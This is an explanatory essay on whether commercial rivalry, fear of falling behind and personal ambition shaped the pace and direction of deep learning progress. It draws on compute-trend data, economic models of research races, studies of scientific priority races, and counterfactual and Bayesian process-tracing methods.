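# Commercial rivalry and personal ambition as drivers of the timing and direction of deep learning progress

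## What is to be explained, and what else could explain it?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, whose internal numbers a computer adjusts automatically from data. In the autumn of 2008, a Princeton student could finish an artificial intelligence course thinking neural networks were a backwater, according to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Understanding AI's history of the field's revival. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which develops such networks, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These spending figures come from *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and companies.

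People disagree about why deep learning moved so fast, and why it moved toward some problems and not others. One explanation is mainly competition, in that firms wanted each other's customers, managers feared that a rival was about to overtake them, and scientists and founders wanted to be first. A simpler explanation is that processors had become cheap, data was plentiful and the main ideas were old, so somebody would have combined them at about that time regardless of motive.

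### Neural networks and training

A neural network consists of many small mathematical functions called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. In Understanding AI's example, a network that reads handwritten digits receives the brightness of every pixel in an image and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. Its weights start at random values, so its first answers are useless. Training means showing the network many examples and, after each one, slightly strengthening the connections that push toward the right answer and weakening those that push away from it.

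The hard part is knowing which weights to change when several layers lie between the image and the answer. Backpropagation solves this by working backward from the last layer. For each weight *w* in that layer, it computes a gradient, ∂L/∂w, which measures how much the error *L* would change if the weight rose a little. It then uses the chain rule to compute each earlier layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. Each weight then moves a small step against its gradient, so *w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

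Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, repeated over as many as trillions of examples, and many chips can share it. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is called its training compute, which outsiders can often estimate.

### From the perceptron to 2026

The training compute estimates in this timeline come from Epoch AI. Our World in Data, which publishes research data, reported the last of them in December 2026.

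| Year | Event | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights | – |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, which others had found earlier | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, beats the previous year's winner of an image-recognition contest by ten percentage points | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
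| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, a network design that handles all the words of a passage in parallel | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model that picks up new tasks from a few written examples | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |

Compute grew about two-billion-fold between the 2012 and 2026 rows. Astra is an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. It also does mathematics. For more than a decade, the best theorem on the spacing of prime numbers guaranteed infinitely many pairs at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports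 that it fell to 186 with Astra's help. Mathematicians have taken up such tools quickly. Epoch AI found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April.

### Pace, direction and release timing

"Progress" in such a timeline covers several things that can move separately.

Pace is how soon the field reaches a given capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index roughly measures this by combining many benchmarks (fixed public tests) into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. The rate for models without that technique is 6 points a year.

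Direction is the choice of problems, methods and kinds of system. The two largest training runs of 2019 in Epoch AI's table trained systems to play computer games. AlphaStar, from the London laboratory DeepMind, played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five played Dota 2. From GPT-3 onward, every run that set a new record for size trained a model that works with language.

Release timing is when a developer offers an existing capability to the public. With its safeguards off, OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version OpenAI launched refuses to write such attacks, though the company planned to relax the refusals over the following weeks for people defending their own systems. The capability existed in September 2026, but offering it to the public was a separate decision.

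The distinction matters because a motive can affect one of these without affecting the others. News of a competitor's launch may bring a release forward by a month without making it possible to build the model any earlier. Spending is also distinct, since a firm can triple its budget and get little for it.

### The growth of training compute

Training compute is the quantity with the longest record. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022, chosen for citations, historical importance or a clear advance on earlier results. They estimated the compute used in each system's final training run and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, so each line represents a constant doubling time.

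Compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 (95 per cent interval 17 to 29) and every 5.7 months afterwards (4.3 to 9), according to the central estimates. Annual growth therefore rose from roughly 1.5-fold to roughly fourfold. Over ten years, doubling every 20 months multiplies compute by 64, while doubling every 6 months multiplies it by about a million.

The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For more than half a century, researchers' use of computing grew about as fast as the hardware improved, which can be explained without a theory of their motives. After 2010, their use of computing grew far faster than the hardware improved. Researchers must have been buying more chips, running them for longer or switching to kinds that suited the work better, and any account of the field has to explain why.

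Any explanation also has to fit the date when the fast period began. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden break at its start, and their results hardly change whether they date it to 2010 or 2012. They prefer 2010 because by then several groups were training large models on graphics chips and speech-recognition laboratories were turning to deep networks. Companies had little part in this. Epoch AI's table starts in 2010, and fifteen of its first sixteen models, the sixteenth being AlexNet, came from universities or academic institutes. Commercial rivalry over AI can therefore hardly have started the acceleration, though it may well have kept it going.

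The other feature that Sevilla and colleagues report, a jump in late 2015, involves companies. Beginning with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a group of systems from large corporations used about a hundred times as much compute as the general trend. The evidence for this jump is weaker. There were only 16 such systems, the researchers picked them out by eye before setting a numerical threshold, and they say they are not confident of the distinction. Epoch AI's later table makes the jump look less sharp, since it lists a language model from December 2014 at 3.0 × 10²⁰ operations, not far below the first AlphaGo's 3.8 × 10²⁰.

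Small samples have misled people before. In a 2018 analysis for OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. A later study of 2018 to 2020 found a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses went wrong by fitting a single line through ordinary systems and a few that used far more compute.

Sevilla and several of the others have continued the series at Epoch AI, and the fast rate has held. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended summarising the growth as 4 to 5 times a year. According to its November 2026 dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models, those at or near the highest capability at the time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Our World in Data puts growth for the wider class of notable models at 4.3-fold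 a year since 2010.

The newest training runs fit the trend of fivefold annual growth less well. The largest run known in July 2025, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Astra, fourteen months later, used not quite twice as much, while the trend would have meant more than six times as much. GPT-5 had already broken with the pattern of earlier GPTs in 2025. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the publication Transformer, notes that each of those had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before.

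The largest runs may be growing more slowly, or the records may be incomplete. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest and strongest. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the existing figures a margin of error of a factor of 3 either way where a developer has published technical details, 10 where the inputs are less certain, and 31 for a best guess. The gap between Grok 4 and Astra is within the narrowest of these margins. Final training runs are also only part of the computing used for research and development. They accounted for less than half of it at three companies that Epoch AI examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

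### Three motives

Commercial rivalry means firms acting to gain or protect profit or position against other firms. Fear of being left behind means acting on a belief, which may be false, that a rival is ahead or about to move. Personal ambition is an individual's wish for credit, control, wealth or historical importance, which may align or conflict with the firm's interests.

Commercial rivalry, fear of coming second and personal ambition can all contribute to a single decision. AlphaStar cost an estimated $12 million to train, more than twice the estimate for GPT-3, and DeepMind had no obvious way to sell a program that plays StarCraft. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that media attention might have justified the cost. Such attention helps a parent company win customers and recruits from its competitors, so commercial rivalry could explain the spending. OpenAI was training its Dota player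 in the same period, so DeepMind's managers could also have worried about coming second, whether or not that was likely. The scientists could have hoped to be remembered for achieving something first. The compute record doesn't show which of these motives was at work, and Sevilla and colleagues concede that without inside knowledge they cannot tell whether such projects were a new category or a continuation of the old trend.

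### The rival explanations

The chips came out of the video game business. Redrawing a three-dimensional world many times a second takes a great many small calculations, and Nvidia sold graphics processors (GPUs) that did them in parallel. In 2006 it announced CUDA, a platform that opened these processors to other kinds of work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and did not have neural networks particularly in mind. Investors disliked the plan, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent. But backpropagation also splits easily into small parallel pieces, and two gaming cards could train a network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. On this view, deep learning took off when it did because sales to gamers, rather than commerce in AI, had already paid for the hardware.

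Large labelled datasets became available at about the same time. Fei-Fei Li's team, first at Princeton and then at Stanford, built ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. The team found candidate pictures through Google's image search. It had calculated that students would need more than 18 years to do the work, but hiring people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks cut that to two years. Nobody could have built such a collection cheaply in the early 1990s.

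The ideas behind AlexNet were already available. Understanding AI points out that AlexNet differed little in design from the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read bank cheques, except that it had 60 million adjustable numbers where LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000. If several groups have the same components, losing any one group delays the field little. But the same history can also suggest that individuals mattered. Hinton, Huang and Li each persisted for years against the advice of colleagues or investors, and with fewer people this stubborn, the components might have gone unused for longer.

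Much of the early work also took place in institutions that do not depend on selling products. Before Toronto, Hinton worked for a time at a branch of Britain's Medical Research Council, a public funder, and most of the first entries in Epoch AI's table come from universities. By 2025 almost every entry comes from a company. Public funding therefore explains the start of the boom much better than its present scale, and it does not rule out ambition, since academics compete hard for credit.

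Sincere belief is the hardest of these explanations to test. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases has a reason to hurry even without competitors. Someone who thinks it is dangerous may also hurry, so that careful people build it before careless ones do, and an outside observer can't distinguish that motive from fear of losing.

### Why these are not simple alternatives

Cheap chips and large datasets made certain results possible. Rivalry, if it mattered, affected who paid for those results and how soon they came. A developer's training compute is the money it spends multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's figures, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, far short of the fivefold growth in compute, and most of the long-run growth in compute comes from higher spending. Rivalry would mainly affect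 spending, by raising budgets for machines and for the people who know how to use them. A study that credits progress to compute has therefore not shown that rivalry was unimportant, because the growth in compute may itself be the main effect of rivalry.

Commercial competition and hardware also influence each other. Cheaper chips lower the cost of entering a race, and Nvidia now designs better chips because AI developers want them. When a result depends on both money and hardware, removing either would eliminate most of it, so the shares of the result attributed to each can add up to more than 100 per cent.

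A shortage of computing and a leader's expectations can shape the same decision. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he loved the company's video generator, Sora, but wanted its computing for "automated researchers", according to remarks collected in *GPT 6*. OpenAI didn't have enough chips for both, and Altman chose the automated researchers because he expected something "very big and important" to happen soon.

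Spending can expand the supply of computing power only so fast. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training runs. The leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than the world's because rising revenue and investment let them take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their share may be so large that their growth will depend on how fast the industry can produce more. A firm that is richer or more frightened than its competitors could still outbid them then, but most of the chips it gained would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

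## What do theories of competition predict about the speed of research?

Economists and sociologists had theories about research races decades before the deep learning boom. They disagree about whether a rival speeds up research, partly because another team adds people to the problem but also changes how hard the existing teams work, what they can expect to gain and when they publish.

### Racing for credit

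Scientists compete mostly for credit. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists own a discovery only in the sense that other people recognise their part in it. Anyone can use a published theorem without paying, so the discoverer's reward has to come from colleagues, who give most of the citations, jobs, grants and prizes to whoever came first.

Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, argue that the runner-up gets little because a team that publishes second can't show that it would have finished without help from the winner's paper. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, build on that work to explain what rewarding the first to publish achieves. Universities and funders can't observe how hard a scientist is trying. If they paid everyone a fixed fee for entering a race, scientists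 could collect it and do very little. They instead reward published results, which they can check, and a scientist can claim the reward only by making the finding public. Rewarding the first to publish therefore gets scientists to work and to disclose what they find, while a salary for teaching supports those who lose.

The incentive to disclose applies only to finished work. Scientists withhold partial results for fear that a rival will use them to reach the bigger result first. Companies have reason to be even more secretive, because their profits depend on others not having the knowledge. Bell Laboratories discovered the transistor in December 1947 and hid it for about seven months, until just before the inventors' paper came out. Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote an estimate that semiconductor research was by then so advanced that about 25 organisations could have built a transistor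 once they knew it was possible. A competitor's announcement can therefore speed up research even if it contains no technical details.

### Do scientists hurry when a rival may be close?

Structural biology is an unusually good field for studying research races. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays through them, so two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer. Journals also require teams to upload their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication.

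Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used that archive to measure the penalty for publishing second. The archive keeps each upload hidden until publication, typically for two to six months. If two teams upload the same or a very similar protein while both results are hidden, neither can have copied the other, and the team that publishes second had a finished result that would otherwise have been first. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44 per cent of the pair's citations, so these races are far from winner-takes-all. Hill and Stein also found the outcomes hard to predict from a team's record or university, which reduces the concern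 that better teams win more often and so exaggerate the measured penalty.

Scientists expect scooping to be much more common and more damaging than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine having just submitted a paper. On average, they put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 per cent, compared with the 3 per cent implied by the archive, and they expected to lose 59 per cent of their citations if scooped. Scientists who hurry may therefore be responding to a risk that they overestimate several times over.

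In their companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined whether scientists do hurry. They could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they estimated how attractive each protein was by predicting its citations from facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure were about 60 per cent more likely to lead to a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them about two and a half months sooner, when the typical time from collecting the X-ray data to uploading the structure was 1.8 years, and the structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

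The result for speed is less robust than the result for quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in time shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Attractive proteins may also be harder to work on, which would lower quality even if nobody rushed. To account for this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and which publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups took slightly longer over attractive proteins, while ordinary laboratories took less time. If competition explains the difference between these patterns, it shortens projects by a little over four months and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

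But the structural genomics groups also uploaded their structures about a year sooner than ordinary laboratories did, regardless of how attractive the protein was. Their proteins were somewhat smaller and simpler, and they often didn't write a paper, whereas ordinary laboratories usually held their data back until they had a manuscript. Competition for credit seems to have made ordinary laboratories work faster than they otherwise would have, but they were still slower than teams that had a duty to release data and less interest in credit.

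The clearest evidence on motive comes from a survey experiment by Hill and Stein. They asked some structural biologists to imagine that almost certainly nobody else was working on their project, and others to imagine that another team almost certainly was. The 309 who replied expected to take 17 months without a rival and 11 months with one. A wider survey asked the same questions of scientists in ten fields, including structural biology, and received 8,237 complete replies. In every field, the threat of a rival shortened the expected time. The answers concern only imaginary projects, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the result reflects other differences between contested and uncontested projects.

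Hurrying can also delay the result that people need. In an example from *Race to the Bottom*, a biologist spends six months on a blurred structure when a year would have produced a sharp one. The next team needs new crystals and new data to improve on it, so the two teams spend a total of eighteen months on work that one could have done in twelve. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

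These theories also predict that scientists will crowd into a problem only if they agree that it is important and can tell in advance that solving it will bring recognition. A field with a clear list of unsolved problems should therefore have more races than one where somebody is trying to start a line of inquiry that colleagues consider hopeless.

### The simplest patent race

Firms mostly race for profit, and economists often describe this with a patent race model, in which rivals spend on research and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a 1980 reply by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde set out the standard early versions.

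In the simplest form, each lab succeeds at a constant rate of *h* a year, however long it has already been trying. The probability that one lab has still not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). If *N* labs work independently, the probability that all of them are still trying is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, or e^(−*Nht*). The expected wait for the first success is the area under this curve:

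∫₀^∞ e^(−*Nht*) d*t* = 1/(*Nh*)

| Labs | Success rate of each, per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.67 years |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.11 years |

Going from one lab to three shortens the expected wait by 3.33 years even if no lab works harder. This saving comes only from the number of labs, so it would be the same if they had never heard of one another. If rivalry also raises each lab's rate from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, the extra effort shortens the wait by another 0.56 years, or almost seven months.

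The sizes of the two parts depend on which is calculated first. Moving a single lab from 0.2 to 0.3 would save 1.67 years, and adding two more labs at that rate would save another 2.22. The total is still 3.89 years, but effort accounts for 43 per cent of it instead of 14.

The model also shows that one lab may matter little. Removing one of three labs at 0.2 lengthens the wait by only 10 months, from 1.67 years to 2.5, and removing one of ten adds about 20 days. The delay is longer if the remaining labs slow down. Removing one of three labs at 0.3 adds less than seven months if the other two keep up their pace, but nearly 17 months if they fall back to 0.2. To estimate what a company contributed to progress, one therefore needs to know how it affected its competitors as well as what it built.

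Does a rival actually make the others run harder? The answer depends on how they pay. Let *V* be the prize, *x* a lab's spending, *h*(*x*) the success rate that this spending buys, *a* the combined rate of its rivals and *r* the rate at which it discounts the future. In Loury's version the lab commits a lump sum at the start, so its expected profit is

*V*·*h*(*x*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*)) − *x*

In Lee and Wilde's version it pays as it goes and stops when somebody wins, so its expected profit is

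(*V*·*h*(*x*) − *x*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*))

In Loury's model, each lab pays a lump sum up front. More rivals lower its chance of getting the money back, so it invests less. In Lee and Wilde's model, labs pay running costs until one of them makes the discovery. More rivals also shorten the time each lab expects to pay, so it spends more. In both models, the discovery comes sooner when there are more labs. AI developers have both kinds of cost. Ordering a data centre two years ahead resembles Loury's lump sum, while renting chips by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's running costs.

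The assumption that labs succeed independently is harder to accept, since they read the same papers and buy the same chips. Suppose nobody can succeed until chips become cheap enough, four years from now. The expected wait for the first success is then nine years with one lab and 5.67 years with three. Tripling the number of labs cuts the wait by 37 per cent, rather than the 67 per cent given by the simple formula. The longer all labs must wait for the same hardware, the smaller the percentage by which competition shortens the total wait.

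### Why competition may slow research down

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a firm with a profitable product gains less from inventing its successor than a newcomer would. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a search engine and could earn $12 billion from a new product that would make the search engine obsolete. It would gain $2 billion a year. A newcomer that launched the same product and had to compete with the search engine might earn only $7 billion, but it would gain the full $7 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect. It reduces an incumbent's incentive to innovate but not its ability, so a company may invent something, understand it well and still not bring it to market.

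Firms may also give up when they fall behind. In models by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985), firms can see each other's progress, and a firm that trails by enough may conclude that it will lose however hard it tries. Once it leaves, the leader can slow down too. Two labs that each work at a rate of 0.3 while they are level can expect a result in 1.67 years. If one drops out and the other slows to 0.2, the expected wait rises to five years. Secrecy makes this less likely, because a lab that can't see how far behind it is has less reason to quit. A trailing lab will also stay if it has some chance of overtaking the leader, for example by finding a better method.

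Duplicated work is the most familiar complaint about races, but in the simplest model there is no waste. Three labs that each spend $1 million a year for an expected 1.67 years spend $5 million between them, the same as one lab would spend in five years. Duplication is wasteful if all three pursue the same idea and would succeed or fail together, because they then wait an expected five years, as one lab would, and spend $15 million. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite theoretical work by Dasgupta and Eric Maskin in which competing teams tend to choose projects that are too alike. Spending more to finish sooner can also be wasteful. If each lab must double its spending to raise its success rate from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, three labs will spend about $6.7 million to finish in an expected 1.11 years. When researchers and chips are scarce, the extra resources come out of other projects, which then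 go more slowly.

Rivals may even slow down deliberately if speed endangers all of them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium in which firms respond just to the current state of play, the kind the paper mainly studies. If the risk is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and purely selfish firms can keep to the speed at which safety improves. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for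 a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In this model, the same two firms could race or hold back, so the number of competitors would not be enough to predict their speed.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues combined the incentive to get ahead with the discouragement of falling behind. Their model has industries of two firms that are either level or one step apart. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 100 and a firm one step behind earns nothing, while level firms earn 40 each under gentle competition and 10 each under fierce competition. Under gentle competition, a level firm gains 60 by moving ahead and a laggard gains 40 by catching up. Under fierce competition, the gains are 90 and 10. Fiercer competition therefore makes level firms innovate more, to escape it, and makes laggards innovate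 less.

The effect of competition on a whole industry depends on how much of the time its firms are level in technology. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate and tend to stay level, so more competition increases innovation. When competition is intense, one firm soon gets ahead, and the industry spends most of its time with a laggard that has little to gain from catching up, so more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, following an inverted U.

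To test this, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 listed British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Patenting rose and then fell as margins narrowed, and the curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close, as the model implies. Because innovation can also change margins, they used policy changes that altered competition for other reasons, such as privatisations and the European single market, and still found the same pattern. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American manufacturers but found a mildly negative relationship, perhaps because British firms were closer to one another in technology. Patents would also be a poor measure for deep learning, where much of the important work has either been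 published in open papers or stayed secret.

### Pre-emption

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985) studied when two firms adopt a technology they both already know how to use, rather than how soon somebody discovers it. In their model, adoption gets cheaper every year, so a firm without rivals would wait, say until year five. With a rival, each firm would rather adopt first in year five than second, so it plans to adopt slightly earlier. The other firm then plans to adopt earlier still, and the planned date keeps getting earlier until going first is no better than going second. If that point is in year two, competition has brought adoption forward by three years and eliminated the advantage of being first, without producing any new invention. If adopting first is worth only a little more than adopting together, both firms can instead wait and adopt late.

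The same reasoning applies to a finished AI system that becomes more reliable the longer its developer tests it. A developer that fears a rival will release first could shorten the testing by months.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that pre-emption can also overcome the replacement effect. The search company in the earlier example gains only $2 billion from the new product if nobody else can launch it. But if a newcomer is about to launch it and cut the company's profits from $10 billion to $3 billion, the company is choosing between profits of $12 billion and $3 billion. It now gains $9 billion by moving first, more than the newcomer's $7 billion. An incumbent may therefore neglect a technology for years, then start spending heavily on it within weeks of deciding that a rival is serious.

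### Predictions for deep learning

| Theory | What should happen in deep learning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for coming first | Researchers hurry most on problems that everyone considers important, and publish less as profit replaces credit | Equal haste on obscure problems, or equally open publication as revenue grows |
| More runners | A second lab reaches most results soon after the first | Long gaps despite serious attempts by several well-equipped labs |
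| Running harder | Labs spend more after a rival's advance than cheaper chips and their own sales would explain | Budgets that follow prices and sales whatever rivals do |
| Replacement effect | Firms whose products AI threatens release it later than newcomers with similar technology | Incumbents releasing as early as newcomers |
| Discouraged laggards | Firms that fall far behind cut their spending or leave, and leaders then slow down | Laggards spending more as the gap widens |
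| Inverted U | New competition speeds up firms that are close together and slows an industry with a distant leader | The same response whatever the gap |
| Pre-emption | Firms bring launches forward on news of a rival's plans, including launches of systems they consider unready | Launch dates that don't respond to such news |

When a firm spends more or launches earlier after a rival's success, it will often be unclear whether fear of losing customers is the reason. The firm has also learned that the thing can be done, as with the transistor, and perhaps that people will pay for it. A firm with no fear of its rivals would also invest more after learning these things.

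## How can a motive be shown to have changed what happened?

Rivalry can make a company work harder without making it finish sooner. Suppose a developer can't train its next model until a data centre opens in June. Its managers may worry about a rival every day and ask everybody to work weekends, but training still starts in June. Their messages would prove that they were racing, but not that the race made anything happen earlier.

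### Stating the claim exactly

The claim that rivalry hastened a release is counterfactual. It means that the release would have come later without the rivalry if everything else had stayed the same. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without experiments there are only two ways to test such a claim. A researcher can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or look for similar real cases where the cause was missing. Nobody can observe the imagined case, and the real ones may differ in other ways the researcher hasn't noticed.

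"Competition sped up AI" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what to remove, what to hold fixed or how long the resulting delay would be. Suppose a developer plans to release a coding assistant on 1 June, hears in April that a rival will release one in May, and moves its own release up to 1 May. A testable claim would be that without the rumour, but with the same model, staff, chips and rival, the developer would have kept to 1 June.

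Even so, the estimate of a month's delay may be wrong. If the rival did launch on 10 May, the developer would have learned of it then and might have released its assistant on 15 May. Removing the rumour alone would then delay the release by two weeks, while removing the rival as well would delay it by a month.

People can easily invent an alternative history that suits their own view, so political scientists have worked out rules for counterfactual claims. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, recommends changing as little of the real history as possible. A small change might be that a rumour never reached a manager or, in one of Levy's examples, that the plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 failed. Removing competition from the technology industry would change so much else that nobody could trace its effects.

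The assumptions must also be consistent with each other. When the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, he assumed that people would have developed cars and other technologies instead. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that anybody with the technology for cars could also have built railways. A counterfactual history of deep learning has the same problem if it removes all commercial rivalry but keeps cheap graphics processors, because Nvidia developed those while competing to sell them to gamers.

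Levy also advises keeping the period short, because other events can intervene at each further step. The developer's one-month lead might disappear within a year if the developer and its rival both have to wait for the same new chips. It might also grow if revenue from early customers pays for a larger model. A researcher could be fairly confident about the one-month lead and have almost no idea what difference it made five years later.

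### When several causes were enough

A motive can affect timing even when the result is overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to bring it about. Suppose a company would have built a new data centre either to meet customer orders or out of fear of a rival. It would have built the data centre without the fear, but if fear led managers to order it in January instead of June, then fear brought the order forward by five months.

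If one cause is removed, a substitute may also turn up later. Some historians regard a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of escalation in the Vietnam War. The presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy compared Pleikus to streetcars, because another would come along soon. Rumours about competing AI products may be similar. If managers were ready to act on any alarming news, removing one rumour would delay them only until the next, but removing the rivalry behind the rumours might delay them much longer.

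The historian Paul Schroeder asked how much would have had to change for the First World War not to happen. He concluded that too much would have had to change for the war to count as an accident. A researcher could likewise ask how many laboratories would have had to close, or how much more expensive chips would have had to be, to delay a result by five years. If closing one laboratory would have been enough, its leaders' motives could matter a great deal.

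Levy cites evidence that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it was beforehand. The end of the Cold War surprised most people, yet some later saw it as overdetermined. The Princeton student who left a 2008 course thinking neural networks were a backwater had no reason to expect the breakthrough of 2012, and anyone who explains that breakthrough as certain has to account for why so few people expected it. Predictions and budgets made before an event are therefore better evidence than later explanations.

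### Tracing a decision

In process tracing, a researcher works out what each explanation implies about the steps leading to a decision, then looks for evidence of those steps. Some evidence is a condition that an explanation must meet to survive, which methodologists call a hoop test. Other evidence is a smoking gun, something that would hardly exist unless the explanation were true. In the case of the coding assistant, the evidence might look like this:

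| Evidence | If researchers find it | If they establish that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Managers heard the rumour before they changed the date (hoop test) | The explanation survives, but others may fit equally well | The rumour can't have caused the change |
| An April message moves the release from 1 June to 1 May and gives the rumour as the reason (smoking gun) | Strong support | Only slightly weaker support, since managers may have decided by phone |
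| Staff often complained about the rival that year | Slight support | Slightly weaker support |

The order of events is the simplest hoop test, but announcement dates can be misleading. If a company announces a new data centre a week after a rival's launch, its managers probably chose the site and negotiated for power months earlier. They may still have acted out of rivalry if they expected the launch. The dates to compare are when they learned or guessed the rival's plans and when they committed the money.

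Process tracing can also help distinguish a company's fear of a rival from what it learns from the rival's success. A company that had only learned that a product would sell might raise its budget, but it would have less reason to cut short its safety tests or release a version its engineers consider unfinished. A budget increase alone therefore fits either explanation, but if managers also cancel a month of tests on the day they hear a rumour about the rival, fear of being second becomes more likely.

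### How much should one memo count?

Bayes' rule gives a way of calculating how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, offer guidelines for applying it to historical cases. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ probability if it is false)

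Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that the rumour changed the coding assistant's release date and that it didn't, so the odds are 1 to 1. The historian then finds a memo in which a manager blames the rumour for the new date. If such a memo would turn up 40 per cent of the time when a rumour had changed a release date and 10 per cent of the time when it hadn't, finding it multiplies the odds by four. The odds that the rumour changed the date are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

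But managers may also write such memos to persuade a reluctant board to approve a launch they have already planned. If that raises the chance of finding the memo when the rumour changed nothing from 10 to 30 per cent, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.33 and the probability from 0.8 to 0.57. If managers are equally likely to write the memo whether or not the rumour changed anything, the probability stays at 0.5, however urgent the memo's wording.

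The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one early release in ten is due to a rumour, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the original memo raises the probability to only 0.31. A second piece of evidence can raise that probability further, but only if it is independent of the memo. Ten employees who repeat what they read in the memo add very little.

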